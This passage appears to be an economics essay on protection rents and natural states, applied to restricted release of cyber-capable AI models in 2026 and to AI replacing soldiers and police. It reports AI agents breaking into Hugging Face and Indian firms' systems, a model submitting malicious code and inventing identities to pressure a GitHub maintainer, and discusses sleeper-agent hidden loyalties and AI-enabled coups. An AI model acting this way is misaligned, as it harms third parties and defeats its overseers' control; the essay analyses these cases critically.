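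Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, criticised this line of research for relying on European and Mediterranean history and for testing its hypotheses poorly. They tried to falsify the theory by comparing states across many cultures. In a 2008 book covering thirty premodern states, they found that rulers who depended on ordinary taxpayers tended to provide more public goods and accept more limits on their power than those with independent incomes. This is better evidence than a few European cases, though some of the causation may run the other way, since people pay taxes more readily to a government that treats them well.

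### Peace among armed elites

Bargains with taxpayers matter little if the ruler's armed rivals can overthrow him. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argued that most societies since the first farming settlements have kept the peace by dividing income among people who could start a war. They called such a society a limited access order, or natural state. Its leading men respect each other's privileges, such as monopolies, land grants and exclusive rights to trade, and deny them to everyone else. Each has a reason to avoid war, which would destroy the income from his privileges.

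Two lords might each earn 50 a year from a monopoly on salt in their half of a country. If a war would leave only 60 a year for the winner, and each had an even chance of winning, fighting would be worth 30 a year to each lord, so they would keep the peace. If the king then opened the salt trade to everyone, each lord's income might fall to 25, and both would prefer to fight. Consumers would gain from cheaper salt only if the reform did not start a war. An outsider who sees only the high price of salt may therefore underestimate the risk of abolishing the monopolies.

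van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel (2016), in *The economics of violence in natural states*, object that this theory takes for granted that all armed leaders want to join the elite. In their model, each leader can join it and share in a regular tax, or become a warlord and take everything he can. If *e* leaders join and *w* do not, the elite controls a share of output equal to

θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + wᵐ)

Here θ measures the advantage that the elite gets from cooperating, and m measures how much greater numbers help.

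For example, suppose there are 100 leaders, with θ = 2 and m = ½. If the elite taxes half of the output it controls, 50 leaders join. They control two-thirds of output, and its producers keep one-third of the total. If the elite taxes only a quarter, 20 leaders join, because the others can make more as warlords. The elite then controls half of output, and its producers keep 37.5 per cent of the total. Halving the tax rate raises the producers' share only slightly because it drives more leaders into plunder.

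These figures hold output and the tax rate fixed. In the full model, the elite chooses the tax rate, and people work less when they expect to lose more. Van Besouw and colleagues find that a more productive society tends to have a lower tax but also more warlords. Producers do well only if a small elite still controls much of the economy. The natural state is therefore a less reliable source of order than North, Wallis and Weingast suggest, because some armed men may find it profitable to stay outside the coalition permanently.

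### Why not buy the ruler out?

Dividing income through monopolies and heavy taxes wastes much of it. In the numerical example of McGuire and Olson's model, the autocrat keeps 1 and his subjects keep 2. With the best tax rate and level of public spending, there would be 6.75 to share. The subjects could give the autocrat a pension of 2 to leave office, doubling his income, and still keep 4.75.

The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people will find such improvements if they can bargain easily, their rights are clear and their contracts hold. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu asked why people so often fail to reach them in politics. He answered that nobody can enforce a bargain over power, so whoever ends up controlling force can break it, even if it would leave both sides better off. If the autocrat keeps his guards, he can take the pension and then raise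 taxes again, but if he dismisses them, his subjects can stop paying the pension.

Other economists are more optimistic. Donald Wittman argued in 1989 that competition between parties pushes democracies towards efficient policies, much as competition between firms does in a market. A party that wastes money lets its opponents offer voters something better. But this requires losers to leave office when voted out, and an autocrat with guards can refuse. Repeated dealings can also make some promises credible, as in the model of Bates and colleagues, but only while each side can still hurt the other.

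Japan came close to such a buyout in the 1870s. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, received stipends that took up nearly a third of the new government's revenue. The government began conscription in 1873. Three years later, it made the samurai accept bonds in place of their stipends and banned most of them from wearing swords. Many samurai were furious, and thousands rebelled in Satsuma in 1877. The government defeated them with an army that included many conscripts. Inflation after the war destroyed much of the bonds' value.

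## Does restricted access to dangerous AI create protection rents?

Lane's kings and trading companies owned warships and forts, which served both attack and defence. In 2026, two American developers of artificial intelligence (AI), Anthropic and OpenAI, controlled AI models that could also serve both purposes because they were very good at finding security flaws in software. A thief can use such a flaw to empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital's computers, but the software's owner can repair it if she finds it first. Both developers chose restricted release, giving the models or their most dangerous functions only to selected users. If those users then paid less for protection than their competitors, they earned a protection rent.

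Neither developer is a violence-controlling enterprise, because its main business is general-purpose AI. Lane also wrote about physical force, and a database can be stolen without it. But a developer can still be a protector if it makes its customers' property harder to seize. A swordsmith gives up control of a sword by selling it, whereas the developer keeps the model, lets customers use it over the internet, and can withdraw their access.

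### Who got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The project let selected organisations use the model to repair their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, and security firms such as CrowdStrike, and more than forty other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to groups that support open-source software.

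On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care, across more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these members could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations had spent two months lobbying for admission.

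The US government soon changed the list. On 12 June (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026), Anthropic disabled some access to Mythos 5, a newer model, in response to an export control directive. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, could still use the preview version, while ENISA lost its access. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). For those two weeks, the advantage depended partly on a government's order, as it did for the Venetian and Portuguese merchants.

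OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April it extended its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, although only those in the top tier could use its specialised model. It was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to give its most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

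### Two invented banks

In an invented example, two banks offer the same services at the same prices. One has access to a restricted model, and its security work, losses to thieves and fee to the developer come to 2 million dollars a year. The other has no access, and its security work and losses come to 6 million. The difference of 4 million is the first bank's protection rent. If the fee is 1 million and it costs the developer 0.4 million to vet the bank and run the model, the developer's tribute is 0.6 million.

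The table shows what happens when the developer changes the fee or admits the second bank, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | First bank's cost | Second bank's cost | First bank's protection rent | Developer's tribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 1, second bank excluded | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Free credits, second bank excluded | 1 | 6 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Fee of 5, second bank excluded | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.6 |
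| Fee of 1, both banks admitted | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Free credits make the developer's tribute negative but increase the bank's rent. Anthropic's 100 million dollars in free credits is therefore a good response to the accusation that it overcharges, but not to the complaint of a firm outside the programme that has to compete with one inside.

The developer also loses sales when it excludes a bank. If it cared only about this year's income, it would admit both banks and charge each almost 5 million. It would gain from keeping one out only if the other paid extra for the exclusion, as Bandiera's landowners did. Axios concluded that selective access lets developers keep hacking tools away from criminals while still earning money from the tools. Earning money this way is compatible with a real concern for safety, and a rent can arise even if nobody intends to create one.

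As with pepper, competition could force the admitted banks to pass the 4 million on to their customers, especially if the developer left out only a few small rivals. The advantage also shrinks when members repair software that everyone uses. A bank outside Glasswing is safer once it installs an update that Microsoft made with the model's help, but it doesn't benefit when JPMorgan repairs its own payment system.

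Security firms gain differently because they sell protection. If CrowdStrike can find flaws that a competitor without access would miss, it gains a better product to sell rather than cheaper protection for itself. This gain resembles the profits of Lane's government subcontractors more than those of his merchants. Anthropic limits it, at least on paper. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires members to get separate approval to use the model on customers' systems, and Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications to build the model into products that customers operate. These restrictions also make it harder for an excluded firm to buy the benefit from a member.

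### What members actually paid

After the credits run out, Glasswing members pay 25 dollars for every million tokens (pieces of text) that Mythos Preview reads and 125 dollars for every million it writes. A scan that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs 375 dollars, very little for a bank. OpenAI announced in September that it offers verified government bodies Daybreak Blue at half price but charges them the standard price for Daybreak Red, which gives access to its specialised cyber models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

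Neither company has published what the service costs it, so the share of the price that is tribute is unknown. There is also no obvious way to divide the cost of training the model between security and other uses. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general ability to write code and reason, so it might have paid for the same training even if nobody wanted the model for security. The developer may be making a loss if a large share of that training counts as a cost of protection, but the same fee may contain a lot of tribute if the only costs counted are vetting customers and running the model. Lane had a similar problem with courts, which both restrained robbers and helped to collect taxes.

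The fee may be a small part of members' costs. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that the bank hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 staff repair flaws that Mythos and other models had found, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* quotes a figure of "a couple hundred million plus", but this included regulatory work unrelated to AI. Moynihan expected the extra work to decline as the bank fixed the backlog.

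Access can therefore put a bank at a disadvantage at first. Suppose one bank gets access a year before its rival. It spends 9 million in the first year, mostly on repairs, and 2 million in each year after that. The rival spends 6 million in the first year, 9 million in the second, when it gets access and makes the same repairs, and 2 million in the third. The first bank is 3 million behind after one year, but after three years it has spent 13 million and its rival 17 million, so early access has saved it 4 million. The saving would be smaller if repairs became cheaper before the rival made them, and larger if thieves found the rival's flaws before the rival did.

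### How long does the advantage last?

Anthropic itself soon ended part of the exclusivity. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to Mythos 5.1 and its other leading models. The lowest tier accepts independent researchers on a paid plan. Six months earlier, only about fifty organisations could use Mythos Preview.

A firm that Anthropic turned away could also try OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and found that both showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. Axios reported that by June, OpenAI was letting vetted defenders use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Much of the time, then, the excluded bank in the example would have been one that neither developer approved.

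Such a bank could wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without permission. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June, matched models from February. In a longer simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model from November 2025.

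At $4 million a year, a lead of four to seven months is worth between $1.3 million and $2.3 million. But applying this estimate to Mythos Preview would require more evidence. AISI warned that it did not predict whether open models would match the jumps of April 2026, and a later joint British and American test gave this caution some support. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

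Open models should also reduce what a developer can charge. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. A customer who needs only what the cheaper model can do has little reason to pay more.

But the release of an open model doesn't immediately end the member bank's advantage, because thieves can download the model too. Before the release, few thieves have such a tool, so the excluded bank may lose little by lacking one. Afterwards, the excluded bank can search its systems for flaws, but so can any thief, and the member bank fixed similar flaws months earlier. The member's advantage could therefore be largest just after the release.

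New models can also restart the process. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Existing Glasswing members move into Anthropic's highest tier without new approval for its current models, while newcomers go through an in-depth review conducted in collaboration with the US government. An organisation that is always among the first to get access could earn a lasting rent from a series of short leads.

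### Making the danger and selling the defence

Moynihan cautioned banks in an interview that the people developing the software were also trying to sell them services. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft Anthropic blog post, leaked before the launch, that warned of coming models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". By November, OpenAI was offering AI agents that test a customer's software for weaknesses and others that prepare the repairs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026). Moynihan did not accuse anyone of racketeering, but a company that helps to create such models and then charges for protection from them may look like Tilly's racketeer.

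The developer is like the private guard, who makes customers an offer, and unlike the gang that smashes windows. A bank that declines the service is exposed to thieves, but the developer does not send them. The damage to refusers, D in the example of the village and its lord, is therefore zero, and the fee reflects only the value of the protection. Many organisations in 2026 had the opposite complaint to Lane's taxpayers, because they wanted to pay and the developer would not sell to them.

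The moral baseline is less favourable to the developers. Someone who believes that developers owe the public protection from any danger they add could compare their fees to the cash that the police officer demands before answering a call. Both companies have done some of this work without charge. Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company was using a significant amount of its computing power to repair open-source software for free.

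Tilly's test depends on how much of the danger the protector controls. Suppose a bank would spend or lose 3 million dollars a year without any advanced cyber models, and the models raise this to 6 million. Access to a restricted model brings it down to 2 million, including the fee. The access is worth 4 million to the bank, but 3 million of that only offsets the harm the models caused. Compared with a world without the models, a bank with access is 1 million better off and an excluded bank is 3 million worse off.

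The developers mainly reply that competitors would build the same capability anyway. If so, the bank's costs would have risen to 6 million whether or not this developer existed, and all of the 4 million is real protection. The near-simultaneous jumps in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 support this reply, as does the short lag of open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to the other, and each may be right that it adds little danger on its own, even if the two together brought the danger forward by a year or more. Mehlum and colleagues' private protectors were in much the same position. If open developers also learn from the leaders' work, their speed is not fully independent evidence that the capability would have arrived anyway, either.

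The developers also argue that defenders need a head start. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says trusted defenders should have the best tools before attackers can use AI on a large scale. This is a strong argument for not giving everyone the full model on the first day, but a weaker one for any particular list of members. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 had Mythos Preview in June, roughly one in a thousand at best. Those 200 maintain software that many others use, so their access helps more organisations than the ratio suggests. However, some security researchers told the news site TechCrunch that even the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open models.

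The subsidies make it hard to believe that the developers were simply extorting money from frightened customers. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source defenders, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised a billion dollars in subsidised access, training and support. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists water systems, electricity providers and local governments among the intended recipients, the kind of customers that could otherwise afford least. However, a credit costs the developer less than its face value if the list price includes a profit, and a discount can attract customers who will pay full price later.

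Governments complicate the claim that nobody attacks those who do not pay. In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency to use Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The US government also helps decide who gets access to Anthropic's highest tier. If it offered foreign organisations access in return for cooperation and attacked those that refused, D would no longer be zero. No such offer has come to light, and if one were made, the racketeer would be the government rather than the developer.

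### When the developers' own models broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-in.

The same month, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test on a simulated network. After failing to get the information it was supposed to retrieve, it submitted malicious code to the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and invented identities to pressure the person who ran the project into accepting it. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the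 record, the model began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its general releases.

These cases weaken the reply that competitors would have created the danger anyway. That reply applies to tools that criminals might have got from someone else, but Hugging Face would not have suffered this break-in if OpenAI had kept its test properly closed. Each developer controls this part of the danger, as Tilly said a racketeer does.

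This case lacks any link to payment. Neither victim had refused to buy anything, and neither could have stopped the attack by becoming a customer. A man whose guard dogs escape and bite strangers is negligent and may owe them compensation, but he is not running a protection racket, even if he also sells fences. He would come close to running one if he noticed that his fence sales rose after each bite and then left the gate open.

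OpenAI's response suggests that it did not want the break-ins to happen. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which probably lost it sales. It also set traps in a simulated test to see whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. The break-ins were also probably a small part of what customers fear, since Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps 500 billion dollars a year.

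Clients can also become vulnerable to their protector. CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, recently revealed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' sensitive data, and The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. CERT-In now has access to Mythos, but is trying it only on small amounts of data because officials worry about exposing weaknesses in government systems on a company's servers. Russian businesses had a similar reason to be wary of "roofs", or protectors, that knew their affairs. The cost of protection includes any such risk, even though clients are not billed for it.

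### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence on prices would be contracts, together with the developer's costs of vetting customers and running the model. These would show the tribute directly, except for the problem of training costs. It would also help to know why prices change. If the fee for a given capability falls when an open model can match it, the developer is behaving like an ordinary competitive seller. If customers pay more for the same service after an attack frightens them, the fee looks more like what Sicilian mafiosi charged, which depended on the customer's position.

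Admission rules matter more for the protection rent. Anthropic considers an applicant's security, its line of work, the laws of its country, and the risk that someone will pass the capability on. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, spies or police. These criteria are reasonable, but we can't judge their effect without a list of who applied, who was refused and why. Such a list could show whether a small foreign bank with good security has the same chance of admission as a large American one, and whether the developers favour their business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners and also sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

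A researcher could measure the effect on losses by comparing organisations that joined in June with similar ones that got access only in October. She would need to count repair costs as well as thefts, and to check that the two groups had similar losses before April. Comparing members with non-members would mislead, as it would have in El Salvador, because Anthropic chose members whose software was unusually important and therefore attractive to attackers. Repairs to shared software would also make non-members safer, which would hide part of the benefit.

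Insurance premiums might give an earlier answer, since many companies insure themselves against cyberattacks and insurers have good reason to estimate the risk correctly. If insurers charge a member less than an otherwise similar non-member, the difference is a rough estimate of how much safer they think the member is. Subtracting the member's fee and any extra cost of repairs from that difference would estimate its protection rent. To test the accusation of racketeering, the researcher would count how many victims of break-ins by developers' models had recently turned down an offer of protection.

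## What changes if machines replace soldiers and police?

Until now, rulers have needed people to carry out their threats. Roman emperors paid the Praetorian Guard, and Sicilian landowners paid men whose reputations frightened thieves. Such guards take a share of the surplus from protection, and they can refuse orders. Machines that did the same work would draw no wages and, depending on their design, might never refuse.

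*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which dependence on human soldiers and police restrains a government. If the government antagonises them too much, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they could overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers, or a whole service, can also refuse a particular order. Money protects a ruler better against coups than against refusals, because a well-paid soldier has less reason to join a plot but may still refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his sister.

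This restraint has often failed, especially when the victims were strangers to the soldiers, as in the Banda Islands. Guards can also endanger the ruler they protect, as when the Praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax. An elected government that fears its generals might be safer with machines, provided the machines obeyed it and nobody else could take control of them.

### What a ruler would save

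Konrad and Skaperdas's model of a single ruler gives a rough idea of the money at stake. The figures for machines below apply their equations to a case they did not discuss. In their harsher example, a subject who spends a share x of her effort on resisting the ruler keeps x² of her crop. Out of 100 people, 10 belong to the ruler's elite corps, 9 are ordinary guards and 81 farm. The farmers grow 27 units of crop, and the ruler takes 15. He pays his 19 armed employees a total of 2.8, which is what they could have earned by farming, and keeps about 12.2.

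If machines do the work of all 19 guards and cost nothing, the former guards take up farming, output rises to 33.3, and the ruler keeps 18.5. Of the extra 6.3 he gets, 2.8 is pay he no longer owes and 3.5 is what he takes from the new farmers. Each subject still gets 0.148, because she can resist him no better than before.

| | Human guards | Free machines | Free machines that also make hiding harder |
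|---|---|---|---|
| People farming | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 27 | 33.3 | 25 |
| Ruler takes | 15 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Ruler pays to guards and elite corps | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler clears | 12.2 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Each subject gets | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.105 |

The ruler would gain even if a machine cost twice a guard's wage, because each guard replaced is worth a third of a unit to him. If he had to pay his guards double to keep them loyal, as the government in Besley and Robinson's model might, his net income with human guards would be only 9.4 units, and free machines would almost double it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to own and run, and could cost less than 1 dollar an hour once factories mass-produce them. Robots would have to improve a great deal to match people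 at every task.

The last column of the table assumes that machines are also better than people at finding hidden grain, so a subject keeps only x³ of her crop. She then does best by spending three-quarters of her effort on resistance instead of two-thirds, so she grows less and ends up with 0.105. The ruler clears 14.5, which is more than he had with human guards but less than he would get from machines that were no better than people at searching. As before, he cannot credibly promise to take less.

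This loss depends on the formula. Changing x² to x³ halves what a person saves by hiding if she spends half her effort on it, but reduces it by only a tenth if she spends nine-tenths. People therefore put more effort into hiding. If machines instead halved what everyone saved regardless of effort, nobody would have a reason to change how much effort she spent on hiding. Output would stay at 33.3, each subject would get 0.074, and the ruler would net 25.9. Better surveillance therefore helps the ruler if it works even against people who put great effort into hiding, but it can hurt him if it catches only those who put in little.

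### Taking power without soldiers

The guards in this model never rebel or refuse an order, so its figures leave out the change that worries Davidson and his co-authors most. Today, a coup plotter has to convince soldiers to take part. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. With enough obedient machines, a plotter would be able to stage a coup without convincing anyone to join.

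The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote it in April 2025. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots that fully replaced soldiers. They noted broad disagreement about whether and when such systems would arrive, although many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They then identified three developments that would make coups more likely.

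One risk is that leaders could have AI systems made loyal to them personally, even quite openly. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots obey him. The developer trains them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations. A crisis makes this more likely, because an army that expects a war next month may decide that it cannot wait for more tests.

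AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later, one of those successors controls an army's drones. The army inspects the drones before buying them, but it could not observe the loyalty being inserted years earlier. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI systems, known as sleeper agents, that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought describes the deception that developers can currently train into AI systems as basic and easy to discover, so these demonstrations show that hidden loyalties are possible, but not that they would get past a careful inspector.

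The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They could use it to hack an army's machines, or to design and build weapons in secret without human workers who might report them. They could do this even if the army had never bought a robot from them. This danger also complicates the case for restricted release, because a company that keeps dangerous functions away from criminals also keeps them away from most of the people who might check on its executives. Forethought therefore recommends sharing such capabilities with several independent parties, a compromise between releasing them to everyone and leaving them with one company.

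These dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff obey only him can insert hidden loyalties more easily, and one whose models are far more capable than the inspectors' can hide those loyalties from them.

No army has replaced its soldiers with machines, so most of this argument rests on scenarios. History does support one step in it, that a plotter might not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But those forces may have held back because they sympathised with the plotters or did not want to shoot fellow soldiers. Soldiers might be much readier to shoot at robots.

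### Losing the check gradually

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose this check without anyone plotting to remove it. Governments have ordinary reasons to automate their armies and police. A state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Machines may also cost less and, if their owners can control them, they will not take bribes, build up a following or object to orders on principle. A police chief who replaces corrupt officers with machines may benefit his city, but he also removes the officers who might one day have refused to arrest the opposition.

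Police machines could also make protest much harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance more pervasive and accurate, and suggest that a state might learn to predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. Most citizens could see this as a success for a long time, since crime would probably fall too.

The two accounts require different precautions. An inspector might find a hidden loyalty or catch a general giving illegal orders. In the gradual version, every purchase is lawful, so an inspector may find nothing wrong. A legislature would have to decide in advance how many human soldiers and police to keep because they can refuse orders, and keep paying them even when machines were cheaper.

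The condition that owners can control their machines is hard to meet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had ordered them to attack it. A ruler who replaced unreliable soldiers with machines might find the machines unreliable too.

### Who would command the machines?

A ruler who uses machine guards may come to depend on the firm that supplies the AI model controlling them. If the model were secretly loyal to the head of that firm, that person could command an army the state had paid for. A milder conflict over supplier control arose in 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed about whether a supplier could limit how the armed forces used its model.

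The armed forces were already using Anthropic's model, Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* repeats an Al Jazeera report that they used it in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to describe how the dispute began. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused two days later.

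TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon's position was that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. The Pentagon's argument has some democratic force, since Americans elect their president but not Anthropic's board. But "any lawful use" restrains a government only as far as the law does, and legislators may not yet have considered what the machines can do.

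The government could have just bought another company's model. Instead, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to 200 million dollars, but the company says its exclusion cost it billions in lost business. Any seller who refuses a customer's terms risks losing that customer, but the much larger loss here was a punishment for refusing, as it was when the lord burned the crops.

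Anthropic sued over two designations, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she pointed to a contradiction in the government's case. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed obtaining its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply goods for national defence. He probably would not have proposed this if he believed the company was a saboteur.

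On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on government purchasing. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. They ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for its decision, because it could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

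On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to early December mention no decision. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

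The two courts looked at different parts of a supplier's power. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already running in national security systems, so it could not secretly interfere with them. The appeals court was concerned with what the company might build into a model beforehand. Both can be right, because a firm may lose control of a model when it hands it over, but it has already trained that model, and the army will want the next version too.

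The Pentagon found other suppliers fairly quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports its claim that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. But the switch was not immediate. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the armed forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. A supplier is also harder to punish when its model is much better than its competitors', and the government kept discussing the use of Mythos while it was calling the company a risk.

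### What could take the soldiers' place?

A ruler with machine soldiers and police would still depend on people, because the machines need chips, electricity and repairs. The workers who provide these could stop work, and a foreign country that made the chips could stop selling them. As one precaution, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that democratic countries share out data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry among themselves.

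How much a strike by repair technicians would help depends on how long the ruler has to hold out. If 1 per cent of his machines broke down every day and nobody repaired them, 90 per cent would still work after ten days but fewer than 3 per cent after a year. A strike would therefore probably come too late to stop a coup, though it could bring down the regime that followed. It would lose most of its effect if machines also did the repairs, which is why Forethought worries about AI replacing civilian workers as well as soldiers.

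A state can also compel a firm or take it over. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), published that October, reported the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after the government learned of a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, and that the controls followed within two hours. Anthropic's compliance is good evidence that a firm in 2026 could not defy the American state for long. But the state could enforce its orders because it had its own police and soldiers. If the firm's machines had replaced them, the government would have had to rely on those machines to seize the firm's offices.

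Taking over the firm does not stop a ruler who wants to misuse the machines, and it removes someone who might have refused to help him. Forethought advises governments to avoid combining AI development in a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

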